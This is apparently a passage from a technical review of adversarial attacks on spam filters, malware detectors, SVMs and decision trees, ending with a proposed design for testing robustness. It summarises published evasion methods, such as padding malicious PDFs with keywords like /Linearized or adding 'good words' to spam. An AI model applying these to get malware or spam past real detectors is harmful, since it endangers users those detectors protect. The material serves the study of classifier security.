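Without an attack, the logistic regression filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but the best-informed spammer needed a third as many words to get spam past it. Lowd and Meek attributed this weakness to its larger weights. When they regularised it more strongly, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to evade than naive Bayes. They expected even stronger regularisation to reduce accuracy.

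Lowd and Meek also tested retraining. When they added up to 100 good words to each spam message, the amount of spam that the logistic regression filter blocked fell by more than 99%. After they retrained the filter on attacked messages, it blocked about as much spam as before the attack. However, the test messages contained words from the same lists as the retraining messages, and new words would have been a harder test. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers find new lists.

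A spammer may be able to evade a linear classifier without seeing its algorithm. This bears on Lipton's argument that spammers are unlikely ever to see the algorithm behind Google's filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek considered an attacker who sees only the label the classifier gives to each input the attacker tests. If the features are continuous and the attacker's penalty for changing each one is proportional to the size of the change, the attack with the lowest penalty alters only the feature with the largest weight relative to its penalty per unit of change. The attacker can find this feature by varying one feature at a time until the label changes.

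If each feature is either present or absent, the attacker starts from a message that the filter accepts and lists how it differs from the spam. The attacker then drops every unnecessary difference, and replaces two differences with one wherever the message still gets through. When neither step works any longer, the number of changes is less than twice the minimum. In both cases the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features. In trials on filters with more than 250,000 features, attackers who used only 1,000 English words did almost as well as those who used 23,000.

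### Malicious PDF files

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked SVMs directly. Each classifier learned from 500 files to recognise PDFs that carry malware, using counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. The attacker could only raise the counts, because adding a keyword is easy but removing one can corrupt the file. The researchers set the threshold so that each classifier flagged 0.5% of harmless files.

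Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear SVM, whatever the strength of regularisation. The best attack on every file was to raise the count of the keyword that the SVM most strongly associated with harmless files, usually /Linearized, to the limit of 100, then do the same with the next keyword. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel was harder to evade but also failed as more keywords were added. An attacker who couldn't inspect the SVM could train a copy on 100 files labelled by the original, and attacks designed on the copy worked nearly as well.

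With 100 features and five training files per feature, this task is neither very high-dimensional nor short of data. The SVM was vulnerable because it relied on evidence that an attacker can forge. Harmless files contain /Linearized more often, so a classifier trained for accuracy will use the keyword, even though it does not affect whether a file carries malware. With more training files of the same kind, the classifier would still find the keyword useful.

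The small neural networks in the study at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs. Their scores were almost flat far from the boundary, so an attack that followed the slope stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack that pulled the file towards known harmless files. The networks became much easier to evade, and so did an SVM with a narrow Gaussian kernel. The second term made attacks on linear SVMs less efficient, because the slope of a linear score already points in the right direction. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) presents the same approach for SVMs with kernels, again including attackers who have to train their own copy of the classifier.

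Biggio and colleagues also attacked a linear SVM that separated handwritten 3s from 7s. The training set was sparse, with only 100 images of 784 pixels each. They limited the total change across all pixels to 19.6, equivalent to turning about 20 pixels from black to white. The SVM classified an altered 3 as a 7, although the image only weakly resembled a 7. They showed this for a single digit and did not report how often the attack works.

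### A linear classifier for photographs

The best-known demonstration on large photographs is in a blog post by Karpathy (2015), *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, which is very probably the post that the doubter on LessWrong had found. Karpathy shrank 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to 64 by 64 pixels, giving 12,288 features per image, and trained a linear softmax classifier to sort them into 1,000 classes. To fool it, he added a fraction of the weights for the class he wanted, such as goldfish, to the image.

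Karpathy reported that his best classifier ranked the correct class first for about 3.0% of photographs and in the top five for about 10%. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time, so the classifier had learned something. But it was wrong on about 97% of photographs before any attack, and changing a wrong label doesn't produce an adversarial example. Karpathy acknowledged that his examples were less significant than those for accurate networks, and he didn't report how much he changed the photographs or how often the changes worked.

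The comparison between his own two classifiers is more informative. The strongly regularised one was right 1.6% of the time, and he had to alter images noticeably to fool it. The weakly regularised one was right 2.8% of the time, but it misclassified, with 100% confidence, altered images that looked virtually identical to the originals. The two differ in accuracy as well as regularisation, but the pattern matches what Lowd and Meek found for spam and Tanay and Griffin for digits. All three studies used linear classifiers, and in each one regularisation changed how easy the classifier was to fool while the number of features stayed the same.

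### How narrow kernels defeat a common attack

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples, called support vectors. Each support vector adds to the score for its own class, and its similarity to the input falls with distance at a rate set by γ. At a distance of 5, the similarity is 0.78 if γ is 0.01, but about 0.000004 if γ is 0.5.

Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, tested how this affects an attack that follows the slope of the score. They trained SVMs on pairs of MNIST digits and limited the attack to 30 steps, because longer attacks made changes that a person would easily notice. These are the results for 3s and 4s.

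| γ | Clean accuracy | 3s that the attack turned into 4s | 4s that the attack turned into 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Narrowing the kernel seems to make the SVM far more robust without reducing its accuracy. The improvement could be abrupt. When γ was raised from 0.1 to 0.125, which narrows the kernel, the success rate of attacks meant to make 1s look like 2s fell from 90.1% to 36.3%. Han and Rubinstein could predict such drops before running an attack, from the distances between the support vectors of opposite classes. Linear SVMs trained on the same digits failed under attack every time.

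But the attack failed for a reason that a better-designed attack could avoid. In the simplest case, each class has one support vector and the score has no constant. Following the slope of the first class's score downhill moves the input directly away from that class's support vector, but not necessarily towards the other one. With a narrow kernel, the input can end up far from both, where both scores are close to zero and the first may still be higher. Subtracting one score from the other does not help much, because near the starting point the first score is so much larger that it determines the direction.

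Han and Rubinstein therefore had the attack reduce the ratio of the two scores. In the simple case, the logarithm of the ratio is γ times the difference between the two squared distances, plus a constant. The squared length of the input cancels in that difference, so the logarithm has the same slope everywhere, and following it downward always moves the input in the direction from the first support vector to the second. The kernel's width changes the slope's steepness but not its direction.

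They tried this on SVMs that distinguish all ten digits, trained on 10,000 images.

| SVM | Clean accuracy | Success of the ordinary attack | Success of the ratio attack | Average total pixel change, ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.0% | 100% | 100% | 19.3 |
| Gaussian kernel, γ = 0.5 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 100% | 17.8 |

The narrow kernel's apparent advantage disappeared, and fooling it took a slightly smaller change on average than fooling the linear SVM. The ratio attack also succeeded every time on kernels with other values of γ between 0.01 and 10. Both figures in the last column are larger than the smallest change that would work. The attack that minimizes total change on a linear score alters only the pixels with the largest weights, while the ratio attack spreads its changes more widely.

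The ratio attack works best when both scores are positive. On USPS, a smaller set of digits from envelopes, the second-highest score was always negative, and the attack raised the success rate only from 38.2% to 71.2%. It can't work on SVMs with two classes, because one score is the negative of the other and their ratio never changes. The ratio attack therefore doesn't overturn the low success rates for 3s and 4s, but those rates come from the weaker attack and don't measure how robust those SVMs are.

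### What it takes to guarantee that a kernel SVM is safe

A guarantee has to cover every possible attack, and for a kernel SVM we can work one out from the distances to the support vectors. Suppose all the support vectors count equally and the score has no constant. An input lies 5 from the nearest support vector of its own class, and the 1,000 support vectors of the other class are all at least 8 away. An attack of L2 length r can increase the first distance to at most 5 + r and reduce the others to at least 8 − r. The input is therefore certain to keep its label if

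exp(−γ(5 + r)²) > 1,000 × exp(−γ(8 − r)²).

If γ is 0.5, this holds for every r up to about 0.97, so no attack shorter than that can succeed. As γ increases, the limit approaches 1.5, half the difference between 8 and 5, which is the guarantee for a nearest-neighbour classifier. If γ is 0.01, which gives a wide kernel, the condition fails even when r is zero. This doesn't mean the SVM is vulnerable, because the calculation treats all 1,000 opposing support vectors as if they were as close as possible, and with a wide kernel that makes their combined influence too large.

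A narrow kernel can provide real protection if most inputs are much closer to training examples of their own class than to those of other classes. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) derived guaranteed safe distances for kernel classifiers in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) built a program that checks an SVM by bounding its score over a whole region of inputs. If the check succeeds, the SVM's prediction is the same throughout that region. If it fails, the SVM may be vulnerable there, or the bounds may be too loose to prove it safe. An input's true safe distance lies between the lower limit set by a guarantee and the upper limit set by a successful attack.

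### Decision trees

A decision tree gives an attacker no slope to follow, because its answer changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) instead wrote the search for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. They reported that random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, were extremely susceptible to such changes on handwritten digits.

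This partly answers the question about gcForest that started the argument on LessWrong, and it suggests that linearity isn't the only cause. Trees can also be fragile because a small change can move a pixel across a threshold. If a tree compares a pixel of 0.51 with a threshold of 0.5, darkening the pixel by slightly more than 0.01 changes the tree's path and may change its vote. If 60 trees out of 100 vote for the right digit, an attacker has to change only 11 votes. Ordinary training selects for thresholds that sort the training examples correctly, however narrowly a pixel clears them.

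### Attacks that carry over to other classifiers

An attack designed on one classifier often fools another. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker succeed without access to the target. It also seems to suggest that different classifiers share a weakness, perhaps one that comes with high dimension.

Han and Rubinstein trained five SVMs with Gaussian kernels on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Attacks designed on one SVM fooled another 65% to 72% of the time, and for linear SVMs the range was 54% to 71%. Attacks designed on the kernel SVMs also fooled a radial-basis-function network 61% to 69% of the time. Han and Rubinstein contrast their SVM results with about 40% in earlier work by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, who studied transfer among neural networks, logistic regression, SVMs, decision trees and nearest neighbours. Part of the difference may arise because Han and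 Rubinstein's attack keeps altering the digit after it has fooled the first classifier, which makes it more likely to cross the second one's boundary but also makes the change larger.

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos proved in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) that some transfer of attacks between linear classifiers is unavoidable. When a hyperplane can separate a training set, the weights of the basic SVM trained on that set give a shared direction of attack. Moving an example far enough along this direction, towards the other class, flips the answer of every linear classifier that separates the set.

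The proof uses two facts about the SVM. Its weights are a sum of training examples, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ and no αᵢ is negative. The products αᵢyᵢ also add up to zero. If w and b are the weights and constant of another classifier that separates the data, the second fact allows us to add b to each term without changing the total, so

w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b).

The other classifier labels every training example correctly, so each yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive, and so is the sum. The two weight vectors therefore point partly in the same direction, so moving an example against w* steadily lowers the other classifier's score for the example's class.

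This holds in low dimensions as well as high ones, so it isn't evidence that high dimension causes the weakness. It also doesn't show that the change is small. If both weight vectors have length 1, a step slightly longer than the SVM's margin is enough to flip the training example closest to the other classifier's boundary. When the classes are far apart, that step is long. For Tanay and Griffin's images with a black or white half, the step is about 35 long, in the direction that turns black into white. All the classifiers share that direction because it is the true difference between the classes.

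Charles and colleagues also state that, for a given training set, a single step length works on every example and every separating classifier. This does not follow from their proof, and there is a simple counterexample. Put two positive examples at (1, 0) and (1, 10) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The SVM's weights point horizontally. A classifier with b = 0 and weights 89 degrees from horizontal also separates the three examples, but the one at (1, 10) has to move about 574 units horizontally before that classifier changes its answer. We can make this distance as long as we like by tilting the weights closer to vertical.

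A second theorem applies to linear classifiers that make some errors and learn from separate samples. With high probability, moving inputs in a single direction fools two such classifiers on a large part of both training sets. Suppose each set has 10,000 examples, each classifier is wrong or unsure on 10% of its own set, and the length of its weight vector times the length of the longest input is at most 10. The theorem then covers about 4,800 examples in each set. Again, it sets no limit on how far the attacker may have to move them.

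Charles and colleagues tested transfer in practice by training 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 random MNIST digits. Attacks designed on one classifier often fooled others of the same type. Attacks designed on networks fooled SVMs much more often than random changes did, but attacks designed on SVMs did only slightly better than random changes against networks. If networks failed on these digits only because they behave like linear classifiers, attacks designed on linear SVMs should have worked better against them.

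The researchers give a geometric explanation for part of this. For some simple networks with one hidden layer, the inputs given one of the two labels form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. If a straight path starting inside such a region leaves it, so does every other path that starts inside and goes in the same direction. The direction from any training example in the region to one outside it therefore works against all these networks. It also works against linear classifiers, since each side of a hyperplane is convex. The SVM's direction doesn't have this property, and Charles and colleagues constructed a network on which it fails.

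### What transfer implies about the cause

We can use transfer to test whether sparse training data causes the vulnerability. We return to the example with 10,000 noisy features from the model of Schmidt and colleagues, and train two learners on separate samples so that the errors in their weights are independent. An attacker designs an L-infinity attack on the first learner and tries it on the second. The next table gives the change per feature that flips the label of a typical input.

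| Training examples for each learner | Flips the first learner | Flips the second learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6.3 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.05 |

When each learner trains on one example, the attack has to be 25 times as large to fool the second learner as to fool the first, because it mostly exploits the first learner's errors and the second learner makes different ones. A change large enough to fool the second learner also brings a typical input to the true boundary, so in this model the attack transfers only at about the size where the true class changes.

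If an attack fools two classifiers trained on separate samples without changing the true class, sampling noise is unlikely to be the explanation. The classifiers must have something else in common, such as a bias in the training method or features they both rely on. Han and Rubinstein trained SVMs on separate samples and found that attacks often transferred between them. This is evidence that sampling noise isn't the whole explanation, if the altered digits still belonged to their original classes, which they didn't check.

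Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the classifiers share features that predict the class but that an attacker can easily change. They altered training images so that a network assigned each one to another class, then labeled it with that class, so almost all of the labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still did well on ordinary photographs with their usual labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns useful for recognizing the classes.

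The PDF detectors show the same thing without an experiment on relabeled data. The /Linearized keyword predicts the class and is easy for an attacker to add, and the same is true of a spammer's good words. On this account, SVMs and neural networks can share a weakness because they learn from the same data, regardless of the number of features.

The account doesn't explain every adversarial example. In a 2019 reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed attacks that fool a network without adding patterns that another network could learn from. Attacks made on SVMs also transfer weakly to networks, which suggests that the two kinds of classifier don't rely on all the same features.

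### What the experiments left uncontrolled

The attacks succeeded on classifiers with about 0.13 to 98 training examples per feature, so they do not require sparse data. The highest ratio is misleading, though, because it comes from Karpathy's classifier, which had to learn 1,000 classes from about 1,200 photographs each. None of these experiments changed the number of features or training examples while keeping everything else the same.

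| Study | Classifier and data | Training examples per feature | What it left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowd and Meek, good words | Naive Bayes and logistic regression, spam | 1.7 | Whether the filters would be safer without features that spammers can add |
| Biggio and colleagues, malware | Linear and kernel SVMs, PDF files | 5 | Whether features that are harder to forge would have protected the SVMs |
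| Biggio and colleagues, digits | Linear SVM, 3s and 7s | 0.13 | How often the attack works, since it shows a single digit |
| Karpathy | Linear softmax, ImageNet | 98 | The size of the changes, and whether the original labels were right |
| Han and Rubinstein | Linear and kernel SVMs, ten digits | 13 | Whether the true class changed; regularisation also varied with γ, though they found that it mattered little |
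| Charles and colleagues | Linear SVMs and networks, ten digits | 13 | Overlap between the random training sets, and whether the true class changed |

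## What a fair test on linear classifiers would require

Published attacks on SVMs and other linear classifiers differ in accuracy, regularisation, norm and training data all at once, so their results are hard to compare. A fair test has to control all four factors. It also has to check whether an attacked input still belongs to its original class, which is the hardest part.

### One classifier, several verdicts

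Suppose that inputs have 1,000 features and come from two equally common classes. Each feature has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. The ideal boundary is a hyperplane, and the class means lie on opposite sides of it, each 3 units away. A learner has found a different hyperplane, whose weight vector is about 37 degrees from the ideal boundary's (a cosine of 0.8).

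The learned boundary lies 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 from each class mean, so the classifier is right 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ideal one. An attacker can flip the label of a class mean with a perturbation of L2 length 2.4. The ideal classifier fails at a length of 3, so the learned one has lost only a fifth of the robustness possible on this data. Comparing the attack with the noise instead makes the classifier look very fragile, because the noise that separates an ordinary input from its class mean has a length of about √1,000, or 32, which is 13 times the length of the attack.

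### Accuracy and regularisation

A fair test needs a classifier that is good at the task. If the cosine were 0.1, the classifier would be right only 62% of the time, and a perturbation of 0.3 would flip a class mean. We would learn more about bad classifiers than about linear ones from such a result, and the same is true of Karpathy's ImageNet classifier.

A fair test should also compare classifiers of about equal accuracy. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, kernel SVMs were harder to fool than the linear SVM on handwritten 4s and 5s, but they were also far more accurate.

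| SVM | Test error | Average perturbation that changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 2 | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 3 | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Gaussian kernel, wide | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Gaussian kernel, narrow | 0.5% | 0.32 |

The classifiers rank in the same order by robustness as by accuracy, so the table can't show whether a kernel helps beyond improving accuracy.

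Comparing classifiers of equal accuracy can still mislead if the test uses only one kind of data. In the example with 1,000 features, concentration of measure implies that if a classifier gets 0.8% of each class wrong, at least half of each class lies within 2.4 of an error, whatever the shape of the boundary. The linear classifier already does as well as this limit allows, so a kernel SVM or a network of equal accuracy could at best match it. The test therefore also needs data for which the best boundary is curved.

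A fair test must try a range of regularisation strengths, because a single setting can produce almost any of the results that Tanay and Griffin describe. Their diagram plots each linear classifier's error rate against its deviation angle from the nearest-centroid classifier. The useful range runs from the nearest-centroid classifier to the most accurate linear classifier, and within it a larger angle can bring greater accuracy. Beyond the most accurate classifier, a larger angle has no benefit, because some other classifier is at least as accurate and has weaker adversarial examples.

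An experimenter who tests only one default setting can't tell whether the SVM's weakness comes from a tradeoff with accuracy or from poor tuning. A better test is to train each method at many settings, plot accuracy against robustness, and compare the curves. Cross-validation can't replace this, because it chooses the setting that predicts best on held-out examples and ignores robustness. The experimenter also has to repeat the process after rescaling the features, because rescaling changes which weights the regularization penalty discourages.

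### Separating examples from dimensions

Many experiments report only the ratio of training examples to dimensions, n/d, but very different situations can have the same ratio. Suppose the learner in the example uses the averaging rule that Schmidt and colleagues analysed. About 200 examples then give a cosine of 0.8. The next table shows the effect of using ten times as many examples, ten times as many features, or both. The added features contain only noise, so the class means stay 3 from the ideal boundary.

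| Features | Examples | n/d | Clean accuracy | Length that flips a class mean | Typical length of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.2 | 99.2% | 2.4 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 99.8% | 2.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 88% | 1.2 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 99.2% | 2.4 | 100 |

The first and last rows have the same ratio of examples to features, accuracy and L2 distance, but the attack is 7.6% as long as the noise in the first row and 2.4% in the last. Someone who raised the numbers of examples and features together would conclude that dimension has no effect if they looked only at the distance, or that it makes classifiers more than three times as fragile if they divided the distance by the length of the noise. Only a grid that varies the two numbers separately can show which one caused a change.

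The content of the added features also matters. If each one carried its own evidence about the class, the class means would move apart and the distances would grow. The grid therefore needs at least one version with added noise and one with added evidence.

### Choosing a yardstick

Whether a perturbation of length 2.4 is large or small depends on what it is compared with. Fawzi and colleagues compared theirs with the average distance from an image to the nearest training image of the other class, and called a classifier fragile if the perturbation was much shorter than that distance.

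In the example with 1,000 features, even the ideal classifier would fail that comparison. The class means are only 6 apart, yet the nearest of 1,000 training examples of the other class is typically about 42 away, because noise in all 1,000 features separates any two inputs. Half the distance between the means is a much better standard here, but it fails for the images of vertical and horizontal lines, whose class averages nearly coincide although the classes look quite different. A fair test should therefore report how the size of the attack compares with both distances.

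A fair test should also compare the attack with random noise of equal length. With weights of length 1, a random perturbation as long as the attack, 2.4, typically moves the score by only 0.08. The noise has to be about 33 long, roughly 14 times the length of the attack, to flip a class mean in 1% of random directions. For the SVMs trained on 4s and 5s, this ratio was about 12 for the linear SVM and roughly 10 to 11 for the two polynomial kernels. The polynomial SVMs withstood longer attacks, but testing them with random noise would overstate their robustness almost as much.

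Fawzi and colleagues left their Gaussian-kernel SVMs out of the noise test. Such an SVM can assign only small regions of the input space to one class and everything else to the other. Noise of any size then almost never moves an input from the second class into the first class's regions, so the measured tolerance is infinite. Reporting results separately for each class would reveal this.

The choice of norm can change the result even more than the choice of yardstick. Suppose all the signal in the example is in one feature, and the errors in the learned weights are spread over the other 999. At a class mean, the ideal classifier withstands an L-infinity attack that changes each feature by up to 3, while the learned one withstands only 0.15. If the signal is instead spread evenly over all 1,000 features, the limits are 0.095 and 0.089. The learned classifier has 5% of the best possible robustness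 in the first case and 94% in the second, although its angle, accuracy and L2 distance are the same in both.

### Exact distances and estimated ones

The distance formula gives a linear classifier's robustness exactly, while an attack on a network or a kernel SVM gives only an upper limit on its robustness. Comparing the two results therefore favors the nonlinear classifier, especially when the attack is weak, as happened with Han and Rubinstein's narrow kernels.

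A fair test would use several strong attacks, including some designed for the classifier being tested, along with a certificate, which is a proven distance within which no attack can succeed. Suppose a perturbation of size 0.6 fools a linear SVM, and the best attack on a network needs 0.9. If the network's certificate covers only 0.4, nobody yet knows which classifier is more robust.

A fair test would keep the inputs on which an attack fails in its results. An average over successful attacks leaves out the inputs that were hardest to attack, so it can make a classifier look weaker than it is. Plotting robust accuracy against perturbation length avoids this.

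A good classifier can still have a low certified accuracy if the classes overlap. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) relates the highest possible certified accuracy to the amount of overlap. In the example, even the ideal classifier cannot have a robust accuracy above 84% if the attacker can move inputs by 2.

### Attacking the input

A fair test has to attack the pixels or words themselves, not features derived from them. As with the Gaussian kernel, a wide margin in those features may guarantee safety only against very small changes to the input.

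A linear SVM trained on the internal features of a neural network is linear in those features, but not in the pixels. An attacker who changes the pixels is attacking the whole network, with the SVM as its last layer. The exact formula for distance to the decision boundary no longer applies to those changes, and the SVM's output is also affected by the network's sensitivity to small changes. If the SVM is fragile under such an attack, that is evidence about the features at least as much as about linear classifiers.

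### Deciding whether the true class has changed

Most experiments count every change of answer as a success for the attacker, and this measure can favor the wrong classifier. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) gives an example in which the true class depends only on whether a feature is above 0.5. The classifier with the best robust accuracy puts its boundary at 0.5 − ε, where ε is the attacker's limit. If ε is 0.1, the boundary is at 0.4, and the classifier gets every input between 0.4 and 0.5 wrong. An attacker can also push an input from between 0.3 and 0.4 across that boundary without changing its true class, so training for the usual measure has created real adversarial examples that a boundary at 0.5 would not have.

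Xupeng Shi and Adam Ding proposed a stricter measure in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*. The attacker has two limits, ε on the total length of the perturbation and δ on how far it may move the input along the signal direction. Let θ be the angle between the learned weights and the signal direction. The strongest permitted attack moves the input by β along the signal direction, where β is the smaller of δ and ε × cos θ, and uses the rest of its length at right angles to it. If the weights have length 1, the score changes by

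β × cos θ + √(ε² − β²) × sin θ.

In the example, cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6. If δ is 0.9, setting this expression equal to 2.4 gives a length of about 2.9. If δ is zero, the attacker can use only the perpendicular part of the weights and needs a length of 2.4 ÷ 0.6 = 4.0.

With δ at zero, Shi and Ding's measure becomes the consistent attack defined by Vilucchio and colleagues, which must leave the true score unchanged, a stricter condition than keeping the true class. The attack of length 2.4 moves a class mean 1.92 towards the true boundary, which is 3 away, so it keeps the true class and produces an adversarial example in the strict sense, although it changes the true score. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the consistent error rate as a lower limit on vulnerability to attacks that keep the true class, and the ordinary robust error as an upper limit.

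In this example the true value is near the upper limit. The shortest successful attack moves an input to the learned boundary, and its distance from the true boundary then varies with the noise. For 96% of correctly classified inputs, the attacked input is still on its original side of the true boundary. The table compares the learned classifier with the ideal one under each rule.

| What the attacker may do | Length that flips a class mean, learned classifier | Error at length 3, learned classifier | Error at length 3, ideal classifier |
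|---|---|---|---|
| Move in a random direction | About 33, for 1% of directions | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Make any change | 2.4 | 73% | 50% |
| Make any change that keeps the true class | 2.4 | 70–73% | 0.1% |
| Move at most 0.9 along the signal direction | 2.9 | 51% | 1.8% |
| Leave the true score unchanged | 4.0 | 27% | 0.1% |

If any input change that flips the predicted label counts as a successful attack, both classifiers look bad, and the learned one looks only somewhat worse than the ideal one. If the true class must also stay the same, the ideal classifier is almost perfect, but the learned one still fails on most inputs. The first measure, which is the usual one, doesn't distinguish a misplaced boundary from classes that lie close together, and the dispute about sparse data is over that distinction.

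(The figures for unrestricted attacks follow from Shi and Ding's general formula. A shortened version later in their paper also multiplies ε by the cosine, and would give 50% instead of 73%.)

Shi and Ding tested the measure on linear SVMs with 361 features, displayed as a 19 by 19 grid of squares. Only the central square carried the signal. They trained each SVM on 4,000 examples with the default settings of the scikit-learn software package, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. The formulas closely matched the measured error rates. The SVMs classified clean inputs well once the class means were more than 2 standard deviations of the noise from the true boundary, but they resisted either kind of attack only when the separation was much larger.

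A small angle between the weights and the true direction matters far more under attack than on clean data, because Shi and Ding let ε grow with √d, as the noise does. Their highest setting for ε is 0.3 × √d, which is 9.5 in the example with 1,000 features. At that setting, the classifier with cosine 0.8 fails on virtually every input, even if the attacker may move the input only 0.9 along the signal direction. The weights have to be within about 2.7 degrees of the true direction to bring the error below 5%. A learner that averages its examples would need about 48,000 of them to get that close, compared with 200 for a clean accuracy of 99.2%.

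Shi and Ding also improved the SVM by keeping its ten largest weights and setting the rest to zero, which brought its error under restricted attack close to that of the ideal classifier. This failed when they spread the same amount of signal evenly over all 361 features. The method requires knowing that few features matter, but not which ones.

The experiments didn't vary the regularisation, so some of the standard SVM's weakness could be due to the default settings. With such data, a very strongly regularised SVM roughly averages the 4,000 examples. For class means 2 from the boundary and the highest attack setting, that averaging would give an estimated error of about 29% under the restricted attack. The ideal classifier's error is 8%, so better tuning could not have closed the gap entirely.

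The measure's main limitation is that it requires knowing the signal direction. Shi and Ding suggest using, at each input, the direction in which the relative likelihood of the two classes changes fastest. That requires a good model of both classes, and anyone who had one for photographs would nearly have solved the classification problem already. They illustrate the difficulty with a handwritten 1. An attack of length 2.34 fooled a network but left the digit readable. They then made a change of about the same length by hand, after which a person would no longer call the digit a 1. A classifier that resisted every change of length 2.34 would still label this second image a 1, which would be wrong.

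For pictures, the best available judge is a person. The judges should see attacked images mixed with unchanged ones and with images containing random noise of the same length as the attack perturbation, without knowing which is which. They should name each image's class rather than say whether they notice a change, because a perturbation can be visible without changing the class. An attack would count only if most judges still gave the original class. If 90% of 200 attacked images kept their class, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

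Human judges can't reliably classify inputs such as rows of laboratory measurements. They may also disagree with the training labels about what defines a class, as they would for the line images that differ in brightness. Synthetic data labeled by a known rule avoids both problems, so a fair test needs it alongside real pictures.

### The best classifier the data allow

Even the most accurate classifier possible can be fragile. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2020) proved that this happens when one class varies very little in some direction and the other varies much more. Suppose one feature has a mean of zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class A and 1 in class B. The most accurate rule answers A if the feature is within about 0.03 of zero, and is right 98.7% of the time. Changing the feature by about 0.03 is enough to flip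 any answer of A, and no amount of training data would prevent this.

A less accurate rule can resist attack much better than the most accurate one. If an attacker can move the feature by 0.1, the most accurate rule has a robust accuracy of about 45%. A rule that predicts A whenever the feature is within 0.13 of zero has a robust accuracy of about 91% and a clean accuracy of about 95%. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) defines the r-optimal classifier as the rule with the highest robust accuracy for a given perturbation size. A fair test should report the distance to both the most accurate rule and the r-optimal classifier, because a learner can be close to one and far from the other.

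Richardson and Weiss also showed that the most accurate classifier is robust if the classes are well separated and have the same small amount of noise in every minor direction. The safe distance is half the gap between the classes, regardless of the number of dimensions. They then built image datasets that approximately meet these conditions, and their experiment comes closest to the test this section describes.

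Researchers in one study modelled each class of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, as a collection of flat, low-dimensional clouds with slight noise around them. They drew new, somewhat blurry images from these models. Because they knew the models, they could calculate how likely each class was to produce any image, which gave them the most accurate classifier possible. They made 12 datasets of faces and three of digits, and trained convolutional networks (the usual kind for images), linear SVMs and Gaussian-kernel SVMs on them.

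On the smiling faces, successful attacks had an average length of 3.14 against the optimal classifier, 2.23 against the kernel SVM, 0.86 against the network and 0.58 against the linear SVM. Perturbations shorter than about 1.5 were almost invisible, and those of about 3 made a face look clearly different. The network was accurate but vulnerable on all 15 datasets, and training on as many as a million images did not noticeably help. The linear SVM was fragile because the best boundary was curved. When Richardson and Weiss added a broad cloud of noisy images to each class, even the optimal classifier became fragile, and the average length of a successful attack on it fell from 3.3 to 0.9 for male and female faces.

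This is strong evidence that training, rather than the data, can make a network vulnerable. The evidence that kernel SVMs are robust is weaker. The reported distances come from attacks that worked, so a better attack might fool the kernel SVM with a perturbation smaller than 2.23. On real CIFAR-10 photographs, the kernel SVM again needed the longest perturbations, but its accuracy was on average 7% below the network's, and the linear SVM's was 25% below the kernel SVM's. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that they searched only minimally for good kernel settings. They also judged the attacked images themselves, by eye.

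### A proposed design

This design combines these requirements and is not a published protocol. It starts with two kinds of synthetic data. The first has two normally distributed classes, so the ideal boundary is flat and the true class of every attacked input is known. The experimenter would train on every combination of 200, 2,000 and 20,000 examples with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 features. In one version the added features would contain only noise, and in another each would add a little evidence about the class. The second kind would be Richardson and Weiss's synthetic images, for which the best boundary is curved.

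The next stage uses one real task, such as telling two kinds of photographed object apart, with three sets of features:

- the pixels themselves;
- hand-made features, such as counts of edges in each direction;
- the internal features of a network trained on other images and then frozen, so that it learns nothing from this task.

The test would train a linear SVM and a Gaussian-kernel SVM on each set, and an ordinary network on the pixels. Every attack would change the pixels, even if the classifier receives only edge counts. The test would run each method at many regularisation settings and compare the methods at settings where they are about equally accurate. If the linear SVM can't reach the others' accuracy on pixels, the task is too hard for this comparison. Weakening the network to match the SVM's accuracy could change the network's robustness in unknown ways.

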